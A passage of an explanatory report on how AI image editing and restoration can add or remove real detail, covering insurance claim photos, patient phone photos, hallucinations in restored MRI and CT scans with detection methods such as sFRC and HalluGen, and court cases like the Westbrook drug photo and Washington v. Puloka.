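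The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence that the problem is rare. A better reason to think it might be rare is that claimants take photographs to show damage, so they would probably notice if a large dent disappeared. They also usually still have the car. Small or secondary damage is a greater risk, especially if they have the car repaired before anyone inspects it.

People in the insurance trade already worry that genuine pictures are being treated as suspect. Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at Woodgate & Clark, raises this concern in O'Hanlon (2026), *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*. In Verisk's surveys, 36% of consumers feared that an insurer would deny a legitimate claim after mistakenly flagging a photo or document, and 35% of insurers named false positives as a top challenge.

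### How insurers check photographs

Most of the practical checks aim to catch added damage, but several would also catch erased damage. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a guide from the law firm Debevoise, suggests asking for photos from several angles and distances, with a reference object in the frame to show scale. A fraudster then has to fake the same dent convincingly in every view and cannot easily pass off a small dent as a large one. Extra views also protect an honest claimant, because an editing tool that removes a scratch from one photo may leave it in another. They help less if the claimant runs all the photos through the same tool.

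Debevoise also suggests requesting the native file, the one the camera saved. Comparing it with the submitted picture can expose both added and missing damage. Metadata helps to show that the file is the original, but Gilham told Insurance Times that insurers' own processes sometimes strip it out. Mureti (2026), in *Why Insurance Claim Photo Evidence Is Under New Scrutiny in 2026*, says messaging apps often do the same and advises claimants to send unedited files and keep the originals on their phones. Mureti's firm sells independent appraisals and the article cites no case of an honest photo being flagged, but the advice is sound and costs nothing.

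An insurer can avoid part of this problem by having claimants take pictures inside its own app. If the app uploads each picture directly from the camera, the claimant has no chance to brighten it first. The phone's camera software may still alter the picture, and a fraudster could still point the phone at a doctored picture on a screen. A live video call makes that trick harder because the adjuster can tell the claimant to move around the car and zoom in on particular spots.

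Physical inspection is the most reliable check for both errors, but Jon Bethell of the insurance broker Verlingue told Insurance Times that sending an inspector to every £2,000 claim is not economically viable. Insurers therefore rely on photographs most in small claims, where a faint scratch or stain may be the whole loss.

Software is cheaper, and 65% of the insurers in Verisk's survey use AI-based detection tools from outside vendors. Verisk advertises that its product finds even small adjustments that most consumers would not consider fraud. Even an accurate alert cannot distinguish a claimant who brightened a photo from one who added a dent, so it is a reason to ask for the original but a poor reason to refuse payment. *When images lie*, from the German insurers' association (GDV), similarly says that a single suspicious detail does not prove fraud and that experienced staff should make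 the final decision.

A wrong decision can have severe consequences because, as Debevoise explains, many property policies become void if the customer intentionally misrepresents a material fact. An accidental over-edit lacks that intent, but the insurer has only the picture to judge by. When insurers can't definitively prove fraud, they often pay the undisputed part of a claim and deny the rest. This compromise works well when an edit has enlarged a dent, but it doesn't help a claimant whose photo no longer shows a real scratch.

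When a written description mentions damage that the photograph does not show, the insurer could ask for the original before reducing or refusing the claim. Insurers could also request originals for a random sample of claims and compare them with the submitted pictures, which would show how often editing adds visible damage and how often it removes it.

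## Medical images: phone photographs and restored scans

Patients who photograph a rash for their doctor want the problem to show, but the phone may soften the rash in the picture before they send it. Similarly, some hospital scanners collect too little data for a complete image, and the software that fills the gaps can add or remove anatomy. The evidence of such changes is stronger for scans than for phone photographs because researchers can compare a restored scan with a complete one of the same patient.

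### Photographs sent to a doctor

Payne, Woywodt and colleagues (2026) warn in *How a lack of visual fidelity in patient-generated images risks compromising care* (*The Lancet Primary Care*) that phone cameras can hide signs of illness. In a summary for Bangor University, they explain that doctors use patients' photographs to diagnose conditions such as eczema, follow treatment and decide how urgently someone needs an appointment. Phones adjust exposure, balance colours, sharpen edges and compress files to make pictures look good.

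Each of these steps can change how a medical sign looks. Automatic white balance is designed to remove the yellow cast of indoor lamps, and when skin fills the frame it can also remove some of the yellow of jaundice. Automatic exposure brings a picture towards medium brightness, which can make an anaemic patient look less pale. Smoothing flattens faint spots, and compression discards small differences in colour, so a mild rash can fade into the surrounding skin. Sharpening can make the edge of a mark look crisper than it is. ICT&Health's *When smartphone images misrepresent clinical truth* (2026) adds early swelling and cyanosis, a bluish tinge caused by low oxygen, to the signs that doctors may miss. A night mode on the doctor's screen can also create a false sign by tinting healthy skin yellow.

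The researchers expect the risk to be greatest for people with darker skin, on which colour changes are already harder to see, and for people with subtle signs. They also mention patients who use AI filters, are less confident with technology, or struggle to describe their symptoms. A patient who can't explain that a rash is redder than it looks in the photograph can't correct the impression it gives.

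The article appears to make an argument rather than report measurements. The researchers write in the Bangor summary that they "found" such distortion, but they give no rate. ICT&Health lists measuring the effect on particular signs among the research still needed. Such studies are difficult because health services often don't store video consultations.

The known cases come from earlier work. *Patient safety in remote primary care encounters* (Payne, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) used qualitative methods to examine the safety of remote care. According to the Bangor summary, research by members of the team has found cases where doctors mistook a malignant lesion for a benign one or missed jaundice or cyanosis, though such incidents are relatively rare. These cases show that doctors miss signs at a distance, but the phone's processing may not be to blame, since a dim room or a hurried look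 could have the same result.

### How well phone photographs work

Other studies suggest that most patients' photographs are good enough for common skin complaints. *Assessment of Quality and Utility of Patient-Taken Smartphone Photographs of Atopic Dermatitis* (Ali, Thomsen and colleagues, 2026) found that 85% of photographs from eczema patients at an outpatient clinic were of good quality and 86% were useful for diagnosis and evaluation. However, a quality rating can miss beautification, because a smoothed photograph may be sharp and well lit but still misrepresent the skin.

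Comparing the photograph with the patient is a better test. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Smartphone-Based Patient-Initiated Store-and-Forward Teledermatology*, adults sent ordinary phone photographs straight to a dermatologist and also had an in-person appointment. An experienced dermatologist's two-way classification from the photographs matched the in-person one in 91.6% of cases, and a beginner's matched it in 90.4%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78 and 0.76 respectively, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 60% agreement. The result is reassuring for that classification, but few cases involved moles or other pigmented lesions. A phone could also change a lesion's colour considerably without moving it into the other class.

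Only one of these studies tested enhancement directly. In *Assessment of image quality on the diagnostic performance of clinicians*, Oloruntoba, Asghari-Jafarabadi and colleagues (2025) showed 18 dermatology clinicians 303 images of 101 skin lesions. Images were low quality, high quality, or enhanced with a non-generative conversion that imitates high dynamic range, a common phone feature that brings out detail in dark and bright areas. The clinicians did best with the high-quality images, classifying 70.2% of lesions correctly when choosing between two classes. A diagnostic AI model matched the clinicians on those images but did worse than them on the low-quality and enhanced ones. The 95% interval for the clinicians' 70.2% runs from 61% to 79%, so small differences between the groups could be due to chance.

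### A healthcare mode for phones

Payne and colleagues propose a healthcare mode for phones that would switch off filters and warn users when a picture is too poor for a clinical decision. Upload systems could similarly flag bad lighting or heavy compression. These proposals are sensible, but a healthcare mode would not correct the doctor's screen or stop a patient from brightening the picture in a generative editor afterwards.

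Until phones have such a mode, a different camera app may help. Writing about clinical and forensic phone photographs in *General data protection regulation*, Cura, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) warn that default camera apps may apply many adjustments and even AI generation, and that phone software favours lighter skin tones. They recommend an app that saves RAW files, which hold the sensor's data with minimal processing, and suggest comparing skin tone and smoothness in the picture with the real skin. *Optimizing Digital Image Quality for Improved Skin Cancer Detection* identifies automatic camera settings as one cause of colour errors and recommends photographing a grey reference card so that software can correct the colours.

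Cura and colleagues allow adjustments to colour, contrast, brightness, sharpness and saturation only on a copy, and only if they make the picture truer to the original. They forbid deleting or obscuring a feature. A patient or doctor who asks a generative editor to brighten a picture could break this rule unintentionally, because the editor may also delete or obscure a feature.

The easiest safeguard is for patients to check the photograph against the rash, which they still have. Payne and colleagues advise them to do this before sending the photograph and to add a written description. A doctor who sees nothing unusual can ask whether the patient sees something different, and arrange an appointment if so.

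### Photo filters and expectations of plastic surgery

Beautified photographs can also change what patients expect from treatment. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Image Enhancing Filters on Patient Expectations* (Taritsa, Foppiani and Escobar, 2025) analysed 426 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About two-thirds came from people who had used AI photo enhancement. This group expected more from plastic surgery than the other respondents on every measure, including better appearance, less scarring and fewer complications (*P* < 0.001 for each).

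The difference is probably real, but the filters may not have caused it. People who care more about their appearance may be more likely both to use filters and to believe in surgery. A general optimism about technology or medicine could also explain part of the result, since using a photo filter seems unlikely to convince anyone that surgery has few complications.

A second survey, closer to an experiment, showed participants a photograph taken before surgery, either enhanced by AI or unaltered, followed by an unedited photograph taken afterwards. Participants judged the surgery more successful when the first picture was unaltered, which makes sense because a beautified "before" leaves less room for improvement. But the difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.151). If the filter had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear in about 15% of such surveys. Taritsa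 and colleagues conclude that filters "may" lower satisfaction after surgery. The data don't support a stronger conclusion, since the participants were online workers and not surgical patients.

The study did not test previews of surgical results, where the risk is more direct. Ilyosbekov found that commercial editors can also smooth the forehead when previewing a facelift. A patient who sees that preview may expect the surgeon to deliver both changes.

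### How a restored scan can gain or lose a lesion

An MRI scanner records an image as spatial frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness varies across the picture. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry edges and fine detail. Recording them takes time, so a scanner can skip some to shorten the examination. A CT scanner can similarly take X-ray views from fewer angles. Restoration software then estimates the full image from the incomplete data.

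The scanner produces *y* = *A*(*x*) + *n*, where *x* is the patient's anatomy, *A* is the measurement process and *n* is noise. When data are missing, two different anatomies can produce the same *y*. Suppose a scanner records only the average of two neighbouring points. Healthy tissue with values of 50 and 50 and a tiny lesion with values of 30 and 70 both give an average of 50. The software can't tell them apart from the measurement, so it relies on what was common in its training images, as with the blurred streak on the car panel. As a result, it can remove a real lesion or draw a false one.

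In an early demonstration from 2018, Cohen and colleagues trained models to convert one type of MRI brain scan into another, varying the share of tumour scans among the examples of the target type. A model whose target examples were all healthy removed tumours, and one whose target examples all contained tumours added them to healthy brains. The experiment showed that the mix of training examples can cause these errors, but not how often they occur in practice, because the mixtures were deliberately extreme and the models were of an older kind.

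Later systems use more of the patient's own data but still hallucinate. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* that some entries in a 2020 competition for faster MRI added false brain structures. In one of their own tests, an AI model enlarged a low-resolution CT image and turned one continuous loop of bowel into two. In another image, it made fatty tissue look like air. Radiologists look for even small amounts of air in unexpected places, so this error could seriously mislead them.

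### Comparing a scan patch by patch

Kc and three co-authors at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, developed scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), a method that compares a restored image with a reference made from complete data. It is based on two observations. Hallucinations that people miss usually occupy a small area, so they have little effect on a score for the whole image. They also tend to appear at middle frequencies, because even sparse data usually preserve the broad shapes, while noise dominates the finest detail in any scan.

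The method has four steps:

1. Software cuts both images into small squares at matching positions, for example 64 by 64 pixels.
2. A Fourier transform separates each square into spatial frequencies, which the software groups into rings, from coarse to fine. For each ring it calculates the correlation between the two squares.
3. The software finds the frequency at which the correlation first falls to a set level, such as 0.5. Up to that point the restored square matches the reference well.
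4. If the match ends at or below a second limit, the hallucination threshold, the software flags the square for an expert to examine.

For a ring *q*, the correlation is

FRC(*q*) = Σ *F*₁ · conj(*F*₂) / √(Σ |*F*₁|² × Σ |*F*₂|²),

where *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the Fourier values of the two squares, "conj" is the complex conjugate and the sums cover all points in the ring. A value of 1 is a perfect match.

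To set the hallucination threshold, experts mark known hallucinations in a few images. The researchers then find the spatial frequency at which each marked square stops matching the reference, and set the threshold just above the highest of these values so that the method would flag every marked example. For the enlarged CT images this gave 0.35 cycles per millimetre, which they relaxed to 0.33. At that setting, the software flags any square that doesn't match the reference down to patterns that repeat about every 3 millimetres.

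In the first of three restoration tests, Kc and colleagues enlarged CT images fourfold using two AI models trained on scans with a smooth finish. In the second, they restored MRI scans of children's brains from a third of the data, using a neural network trained on scans of adults and, for comparison, a conventional mathematical method.

| Image | Restoration | Squares flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CT, smooth finish | Simple interpolation | 36.8% |
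| CT, smooth finish | First AI model (SRGAN) | 3.7% |
| CT, smooth finish | Second AI model (SR-WGAN) | 4.2% |
| CT, sharp finish | Simple interpolation | 39.0% |
| CT, sharp finish | First AI model (SRGAN) | 6.5% |
| CT, sharp finish | Second AI model (SR-WGAN) | 7.5% |
| MRI, almost all the data | Standard reconstruction | 1.0% |
| MRI, half the data | Standard reconstruction | 11.2% |
| MRI, a third of the data | Standard reconstruction | 30.6% |
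| MRI, a third of the data | Neural network (U-Net) | 21.9% |
| MRI, a third of the data | Conventional method (PLS-TV) | 21.4% |

The AI models did worse on the sharp finish, which they had not seen in training. The second CT model's PSNR was more than 2 decibels higher than the first's on both finishes, but sFRC flagged slightly more of its squares. Some of the extra flags may be false alarms, but the result is another reason not to judge faithfulness by a whole-image score.

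The paper's "hallucination rates" count any serious mismatch. Simple interpolation has by far the highest rates on CT, even though it only blurs the image and cannot invent a loop of bowel. A blurred patch is less dangerous than a false structure because a radiologist can see that detail is missing. The lower rates for AI therefore show that it recovers more detail, but they don't show that its errors are safer. On MRI, the network and the conventional method did equally well, so hallucinations in this broad sense can occur without AI.

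The third test used a recent CT method that works from only 36 X-ray views. sFRC flagged nothing at a threshold of 0.33, but flagged several areas at 0.50 with smaller squares. A comparison with the full scan, made in consultation with a medical officer, confirmed errors such as a smoothed bowel wall and false dark bands. The rate from sFRC therefore depends on its settings, which depend on how much detail a doctor needs, and two products are comparable only at the same settings.

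The tests were small. All 188 CT images in the first test came from one patient, as did the five images used to set the threshold, and the MRI test used four images. The researchers and the medical officer reviewed the flagged MRI squares and judged that most contained an anomaly. The researchers also found hallucinations that sFRC had missed, though it detected some of them in neighbouring slices of the same scan. They did not measure how many it misses overall. The method cannot check a new patient's scan without a complete reference, so it is mainly useful for testing software before doctors rely on it.

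### Hallucinations made on purpose

Testing a detector requires images with hallucinations in known places, but people don't label hallucinations reliably. When two experts marked hallucinated areas in 50 images for *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025), their agreement had a kappa of only 0.30. The researchers therefore built a system that creates hallucinations in places they specify.

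HalluGen starts from a diffusion model trained on brain scans. During normal restoration, a correction after each denoising step brings the image closer to the scanner's data. HalluGen reverses part of this process inside small chosen patches. To create an intrinsic hallucination, it pushes the patch away from the scanner's data, so the false structure contradicts the measurement. To create an extrinsic one, it keeps the patch consistent with the data but pushes it away from the true image, like replacing the 50 and 50 in the earlier example with 30 and 70. The diffusion model keeps both kinds looking realistic.

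Kim and colleagues made three versions of each of 1,450 brain images: an ordinary restoration, one with intrinsic hallucinations and one with extrinsic hallucinations. Within the altered patches, the overlap between the true tissue boundaries and those in the picture fell from 0.86 to 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match. Two experts tried to tell the altered images from ordinary restorations and were right 50.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The panel was very small, and its task differed from the one in which radiologists judge wholly synthetic X-rays.

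The researchers then tested common image measures by their AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen image with a hallucination gets a worse score than a randomly chosen image without one. An AUC of 1 means the measure always ranks the two correctly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the measure tends to give the hallucinated image the better score.

| Measure | AUC, intrinsic | AUC, extrinsic | AUC, real restorations |
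|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Multi-scale SSIM | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SHAFE with ResNet50 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| SHAFE with MedSAM | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| SHAFE with DINOv3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images and usually matches human impressions of similarity better than PSNR does. Like the other standard measures, it averages over the whole picture. Kim and colleagues also found that these measures can give a better score to a sharp image with a hallucination than to a slightly blurred but correct one. They link this to the perception-distortion trade-off, in which a more natural-looking restoration can be less accurate.

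Their own measure, SHAFE, gives the worst patches more weight. It lightly blurs both pictures so that sharpness counts for less, extracts features with a neural network, and calculates a distance δ between the two pictures for each patch. Each patch's weight is proportional to exp(δ/τ), so a smaller τ makes the largest distances count for more.

Suppose a picture has 100 patches, 99 with a distance of 0.05 and one hallucinated patch with a distance of 0.60. The plain average is 0.056, barely above the 0.050 without the hallucination. If τ is 0.1, the hallucinated patch gets about 71% of the weight and the score rises to about 0.44.

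The paper reports that SHAFE raised the detection AUC by 0.25, which matches its gain over LPIPS on extrinsic hallucinations (from 0.50 to 0.75 with MedSAM, a network adapted to medical images). On intrinsic hallucinations, SHAFE beat multi-scale SSIM by at most 0.03, though multi-scale SSIM failed badly on extrinsic ones. On 300 real restorations, the gain depended on which network extracted the features. SHAFE reached an AUC of 0.79 with DINOv3 but did no better than PSNR with ResNet50. People labelled those 300 images by hand, so labelling errors may have affected all the scores.

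Kim and colleagues also trained a detector that uses the restored image and the scanner's data, without the true image. It reached an AUC of 0.91 for intrinsic hallucinations, 0.77 for extrinsic ones and 0.73 for real restorations. Extrinsic hallucinations are harder to detect because they agree with the scanner's data, so the detector can only learn which structures look unlikely. These figures don't measure how often restoration software hallucinates, because HalluGen adds errors by design.

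### What regulators require

In the United States, software intended for processing medical scans is a medical device. Most such products reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. In the European Union, software that supplies information for diagnosis is generally a medical device of class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it. FDA authorisations of AI software for reconstructing or processing images have grown by about 25% a year since 2018, according to Kc and colleagues.

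The sFRC paper describes the usual performance tests as poorly suited to finding hallucinations. Tests with phantoms, objects of known shape that stand in for a patient, use simple discs, wires and bars, which reveal little about how software will redraw a bowel. Studies in which doctors read the images are better, but each covers a specific task, such as finding a liver lesion, and a hallucination can occur anywhere. The FDA does not require sFRC, and the paper carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the agency's policy.

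Medical device rules depend on the purpose for which a company sells its software, so they don't normally cover a phone's camera app or a general photo editor, even when a patient uses one to prepare a picture for a doctor. These apps produce many of the pictures that doctors see first. ICT&Health reports that there are also no widely adopted minimum standards for when patients' photographs are good enough for clinical decisions.

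### From scanners to photo editors

The error rates for scans do not apply to general-purpose editors. A scan restorer hallucinates mainly because data are missing, whereas an editor may smooth the skin even in a clear photograph because its training favoured attractive pictures. Hospital software can also compare a restored scan with the scanner's raw data, but a doctor who receives an edited phone photograph usually has nothing to compare it with.

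The patch-by-patch approach is more likely to transfer when the original photograph exists. Brightening every pixel by the same factor does not change the sFRC score, so the method could ignore harmless brightening and still flag a lesion that has disappeared. Nobody appears to have tested this on edited photographs, and software would first have to align the two versions. The method would also miss some changes that matter to doctors. White balance multiplies each colour channel by a constant, which also leaves the score unchanged, so sFRC would not flag a photograph from which the phone had removed the yellow of jaundice.

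## Police and court records: case reports

A case report describes one event in detail. Two American cases are especially informative because the original image survived, so people could compare it with the AI-altered version. In Westbrook, Maine, a tool changed a photograph of seized drugs when a police officer asked it to add a badge. In Washington State, a judge refused to let a murder defendant show the jury an AI-sharpened video of the shooting. Such cases show how a failure happened but not how often failures happen, because altered pictures that nobody notices go unreported.

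### The Westbrook drug photograph

On 24 June 2025, Westbrook police seized drugs, including methamphetamine and fentanyl, from a house. The following Sunday they posted a photograph on Facebook showing bags of white powder, a scale, a spoon and other items on a countertop. An officer had asked ChatGPT to add a police badge to the picture, according to the Sun Journal.

The tool added the badge but also changed the evidence. People on Facebook noticed garbled writing and an unnatural sheen, the latter reported in PetaPixel's *Cops Use ChatGPT to Edit Drugs Bust Photo, Goes Horribly Wrong* (2025). The department at first denied that AI had generated the photo. In a reply quoted by the Daily Dot, it said the odd packaging was "legitimately what was located and seized by officers". Officers had seen gibberish on drug packaging before and assumed this was another example, according to a report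 in the AI Incident Database.

On 1 July the department apologised and published the two versions side by side. In its statement, quoted in Police Magazine, the department said the app had "altered the packaging and some of the other attributes on the photograph" and that nobody had noticed. It attributed the changes to "a Photoshop app", but according to the Miami Herald's *Police apologize after using AI-altered photo to boast about Maine drug bust*, police later told a television station that the tool was ChatGPT. The Bangor Daily News (2025) reported that the department decided to stop posting pictures of evidence and to update its social media policy.

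This is a clear over-edit. The request concerned one small area, so any changes outside it were off-target, and the department confirmed those changes by publishing the original. A masked composite would have prevented them, as would the department's usual method of placing a real badge next to the drugs before taking the picture.

The department's denial is more worrying than the edit. The department had both the drugs and the original photograph, but it still vouched for the altered version because the garbled writing seemed plausible. If the tool had written a believable brand name, people might never have noticed the error. The cases that become public therefore probably involve unusually obvious mistakes.

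The harm was small because the picture was for publicity and the drugs themselves could still be examined. The same excessive editing could do far more damage to a photograph of something temporary, such as the position of objects in a room before officers move them.

### The enhanced video in Washington v. Puloka

Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges after a shooting outside a sports bar in Des Moines, Washington, in 2021. He claimed self-defence. A bystander had recorded about ten seconds of the event on an iPhone, and the defence hoped the clip would show Puloka trying to calm the situation. But the clip had low resolution, heavy motion blur and blocky edges.

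The defence hired Brian Racherbaeumer, a videographer and film-maker, to make the ten-second clip clearer. He enlarged and sharpened it with Topaz Video AI, then processed the result in Adobe Premiere Pro. He enhanced seven videos in total, according to KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*, but the dispute centred on this clip.

The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who had testified about equally often for each side in earlier cases. Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka* gives the most detailed account of his objections:

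- Topaz had increased the number of pixels in each frame about 16-fold, using a method that no forensic video expert had reviewed.
- Objects in the enhanced version had different shapes and colours from those in the source.
- The software had removed traces of video compression that an analyst needs. Compressed video stores only some frames in full and predicts the others from their neighbours. In the original file, an analyst can find out which frames are predicted and treat their details with more caution. The enhanced version no longer allowed this.

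Puloka's lawyers called such criticisms exaggerated and said the enhanced video faithfully depicted the original. But their witness, Racherbaeumer, had no forensic training, did not know what videos the developer had used to train the software, and could not say whether it used generative AI. He agreed that its algorithms were "opaque and proprietary".

Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version on 29 March 2024. He applied the test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which requires anyone offering evidence from a novel scientific method to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the method. The result depended heavily on which community he chose. Film-makers widely use Topaz, as Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* points out, but McCullough held that the relevant experts were forensic video analysts. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court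 Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, he found that these analysts had not peer-reviewed the tool, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. His choice makes sense, because a film-maker wants an attractive picture and loses nothing if the software invents the texture of a jacket.

McCullough also found that the video failed Washington's requirement that expert evidence be reliable and helpful. He found that the danger of prejudice and confusion substantially outweighed any value the video had, because the software used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". He expected the video to muddle eyewitness testimony and lead to a "trial within a trial" about the software, according to Gizmodo.

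The source video stayed in evidence, and both sides used it. Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels* reports that the jury convicted Puloka in May 2024 and that he received a life sentence without parole the following month.

The ruling shows that this defence team couldn't establish that its method was reliable. The ruling is weaker evidence that the enhanced clip misrepresented the shooting, because Fredericks mostly criticised the method and its general effect on shapes and colours. A trial court's decision also doesn't bind other courts, and a better-prepared witness might have made the question much harder to decide.

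### Nearest-neighbour enlargement

Fredericks contrasted Topaz with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic enlargement, three older methods that forensic analysts have used for decades. All three can add as many pixels as Topaz did, so the 16-fold increase was not a problem in itself. They differ from Topaz in how they set the new pixels' values.

Nearest-neighbour enlargement copies each recorded pixel into a block. If the enlargement is fourfold in each direction, one pixel becomes a block of 16 identical pixels. Suppose a dark sleeve has a brightness of 40 and the bright object beside it has a brightness of 200. A row of these two pixels becomes

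40, 40, 40, 40, 200, 200, 200, 200.

Every value in the new row comes directly from the camera file, and anyone can recover the original by keeping one pixel from each block. Bilinear enlargement instead blends neighbouring pixels in proportion to their distance. The same two pixels become

40, 40, 60, 100, 140, 180, 200, 200.

The values between 40 and 200 are new, but a fixed formula calculates them from the recorded pixels nearby. Bicubic enlargement uses a more complicated formula and more of the nearby pixels.

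A learned enlarger also uses patterns from its training images, so it might turn the bright patch into the rounded corner of a phone or the barrel of a gun. An analyst can't tell from the two recorded pixels alone why it produced one or the other.

The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), whose members include federal, state and local law enforcement agencies, considers nearest-neighbour interpolation the most accurate method for preserving detail in small objects. It helps to avoid distorting objects that cover only a few pixels. The result looks crude, and a round object may appear square, but jurors can see how little the camera recorded because each original pixel still appears as a square.

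SWGDE also warns that analysts may struggle to identify what a machine-learning method did to an image and to repeat the steps accurately. According to Resch, SWGDE has published detailed standards for acceptable video enhancement, and generative enlargement is not among the methods it endorses. Its guidance is not law, but it helps to show what forensic analysts accept, which is the issue under the Frye test.

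Repeatability is the easier of these problems to solve. A developer could lock the software version, settings and random starting values so that two laboratories get identical results. But both results would contain the same invented gun barrel, so repeatability alone would not make the method accurate.

### Sharpened pictures and false identifications

In January 2026, someone used AI to enhance a still from blurry bystander footage of a shooting in Minneapolis, and the picture spread widely. According to anlen and Cizek, it distorted people's limbs and led some viewers to believe that Alex Pretti was holding a gun, when he was holding a phone.

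In another case, AI enhancement made people doubt a correct identification. Social media users compared an enhanced still from a distant, low-quality video of Ghislaine Maxwell's deposition with other photographs of her, and claimed that differences in the face proved the woman in the video was someone else. Hany Farid, a specialist in media forensics, attributed the differences to both AI-generated detail and optical distortion, which can change how a face looks at different distances and through different lenses. There is no credible evidence that the woman was someone else.

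Both errors arose on social media, not in a police investigation or a trial. Enhanced pictures could still affect a trial if witnesses see them online before they testify. A witness who remembers only a dark object in a man's hand may later remember a gun, and showing the original video in court would not necessarily correct that memory.

More than a dozen people have been wrongfully arrested based on facial recognition in recent years, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. These arrests are not evidence of harm from enhancement, because facial recognition software can match even an unaltered photograph to the wrong person. Enhancement could contribute to such arrests if police sharpened a blurred face before searching for it, because the software would then compare a partly invented face with real ones.

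### Authentic pictures can still be unreliable

A party authenticates a photograph by showing that it is what the party says it is. This does not show that the processing is reliable, because an authentic photograph may have passed through software that changed what it is supposed to prove. If the claimant with the scratched car door truthfully testifies that the picture shows her door after the accident, her testimony would normally authenticate the picture, but it would not show that her editing software had preserved the scratch.

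US federal courts also apply different standards to authenticity and expert evidence. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is authentic. Rule 702 requires the judge to find it more likely than not that an expert's method is reliable and that the expert applied it reliably. Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the federal committee on evidence rules, describes the threshold for authenticity as "significantly lower" in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*.

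Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the distinction between authentication and reliability by letting a party authenticate the output of a process with evidence that the process "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a committee memo that criticised the wording for this reason, but warned that repealing the provision could cause problems for other evidence, such as the output of simple machines.

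A party might also try to avoid the question of reliability by calling an enhanced video a copy. Federal courts usually admit a duplicate as readily as an original, but a duplicate must accurately reproduce the original. Resch argues that a video with adjusted brightness or contrast often meets this definition, while one with generated detail does not. The argument is sound, because people usually generate detail when the original doesn't show it. Calling the video a visual aid would not avoid the question either, since a visual aid must also represent events fairly and accurately.

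### Proposed federal rules

Rule 702 already covers an expert who relies on AI, so a federal court could handle a case like Puloka without a new rule. The gap is AI output presented to the jury without an expert, such as a blurred face that a detective sharpened with a phone app. Furman's committee has drafted two rules on AI evidence, but neither is in force.

| Rule | What it covers | What a party must show | Status |
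|---|---|---|---|
| 702 | Expert testimony, including an expert's use of AI | Sufficient facts, reliable methods and reliable application | In force |
| Draft 707 | AI output offered without an expert that would otherwise count as expert testimony | The same, ordinarily by providing an expert | Revised in May 2026, not adopted |
| Draft 901(c) | Items that the other side says generative AI fabricated, wholly or partly | First, the challenger needs evidence of fabrication; then the party offering the item must show that it is probably authentic | Working draft |

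The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish Rule 707 for comment, according to Proskauer. Some lawyers saw no need for a new rule, while other commenters, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts. Most commenters thought the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad.

The revised draft concerns "artificial intelligence" and would require advance notice to the other side. A court could accept other proof of reliability in place of an expert only in exceptional circumstances. The accompanying note lists four questions: whether the training data suit the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have examined it, and whether others can reproduce the result. Racherbaeumer could not have answered most of them satisfactorily.

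It is less clear whether Rule 707 would cover the detective's sharpened picture of the face. The rule applies only to output equivalent to expert testimony, and a prosecutor could argue that a picture is not an opinion. The better view is that this picture amounts to an opinion about what the face looked like, because the app predicted features that the camera did not record. The rule's final wording or note should make this explicit.

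The draft also has poor prospects. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it, leaving it more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether either draft was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

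Draft Rule 901(c) is mainly about deepfakes, but one point in its note also applies to accidental edits. A witness with personal knowledge of an event may honestly believe that a fabricated picture of it is genuine, so the witness's testimony would not ordinarily be enough once the other side had produced evidence of fabrication. The Westbrook officers made this kind of honest mistake. But the rule would help only if the other side already had some evidence of fabrication, which is difficult to obtain without the original. It is also unclear whether a photograph is partly "fabricated" if an editor has only removed a scratch.

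The committee is cautious partly because few cases have come to court. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 federal judges in which only 15, or about 1.5%, reported having dealt with deepfake issues. The figure is a reasonable argument against rushing a rule on deepfakes, but it is weak evidence about accidental over-edits. The survey counted judges who knew of a dispute, and an over-edited photograph causes no dispute if both sides think it is accurate.

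Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, suggests treating AI output as hearsay, which generally means witnesses can't repeat what another person told them. His summary, reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), explains that courts could still admit some AI output under the hearsay rules. His main examples are statements, such as ChatGPT naming a culprit, and his approach would be harder to apply to a sharpened photograph. In Canada, Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the committee expected to have the text in November.

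### When a court might admit an enhanced video

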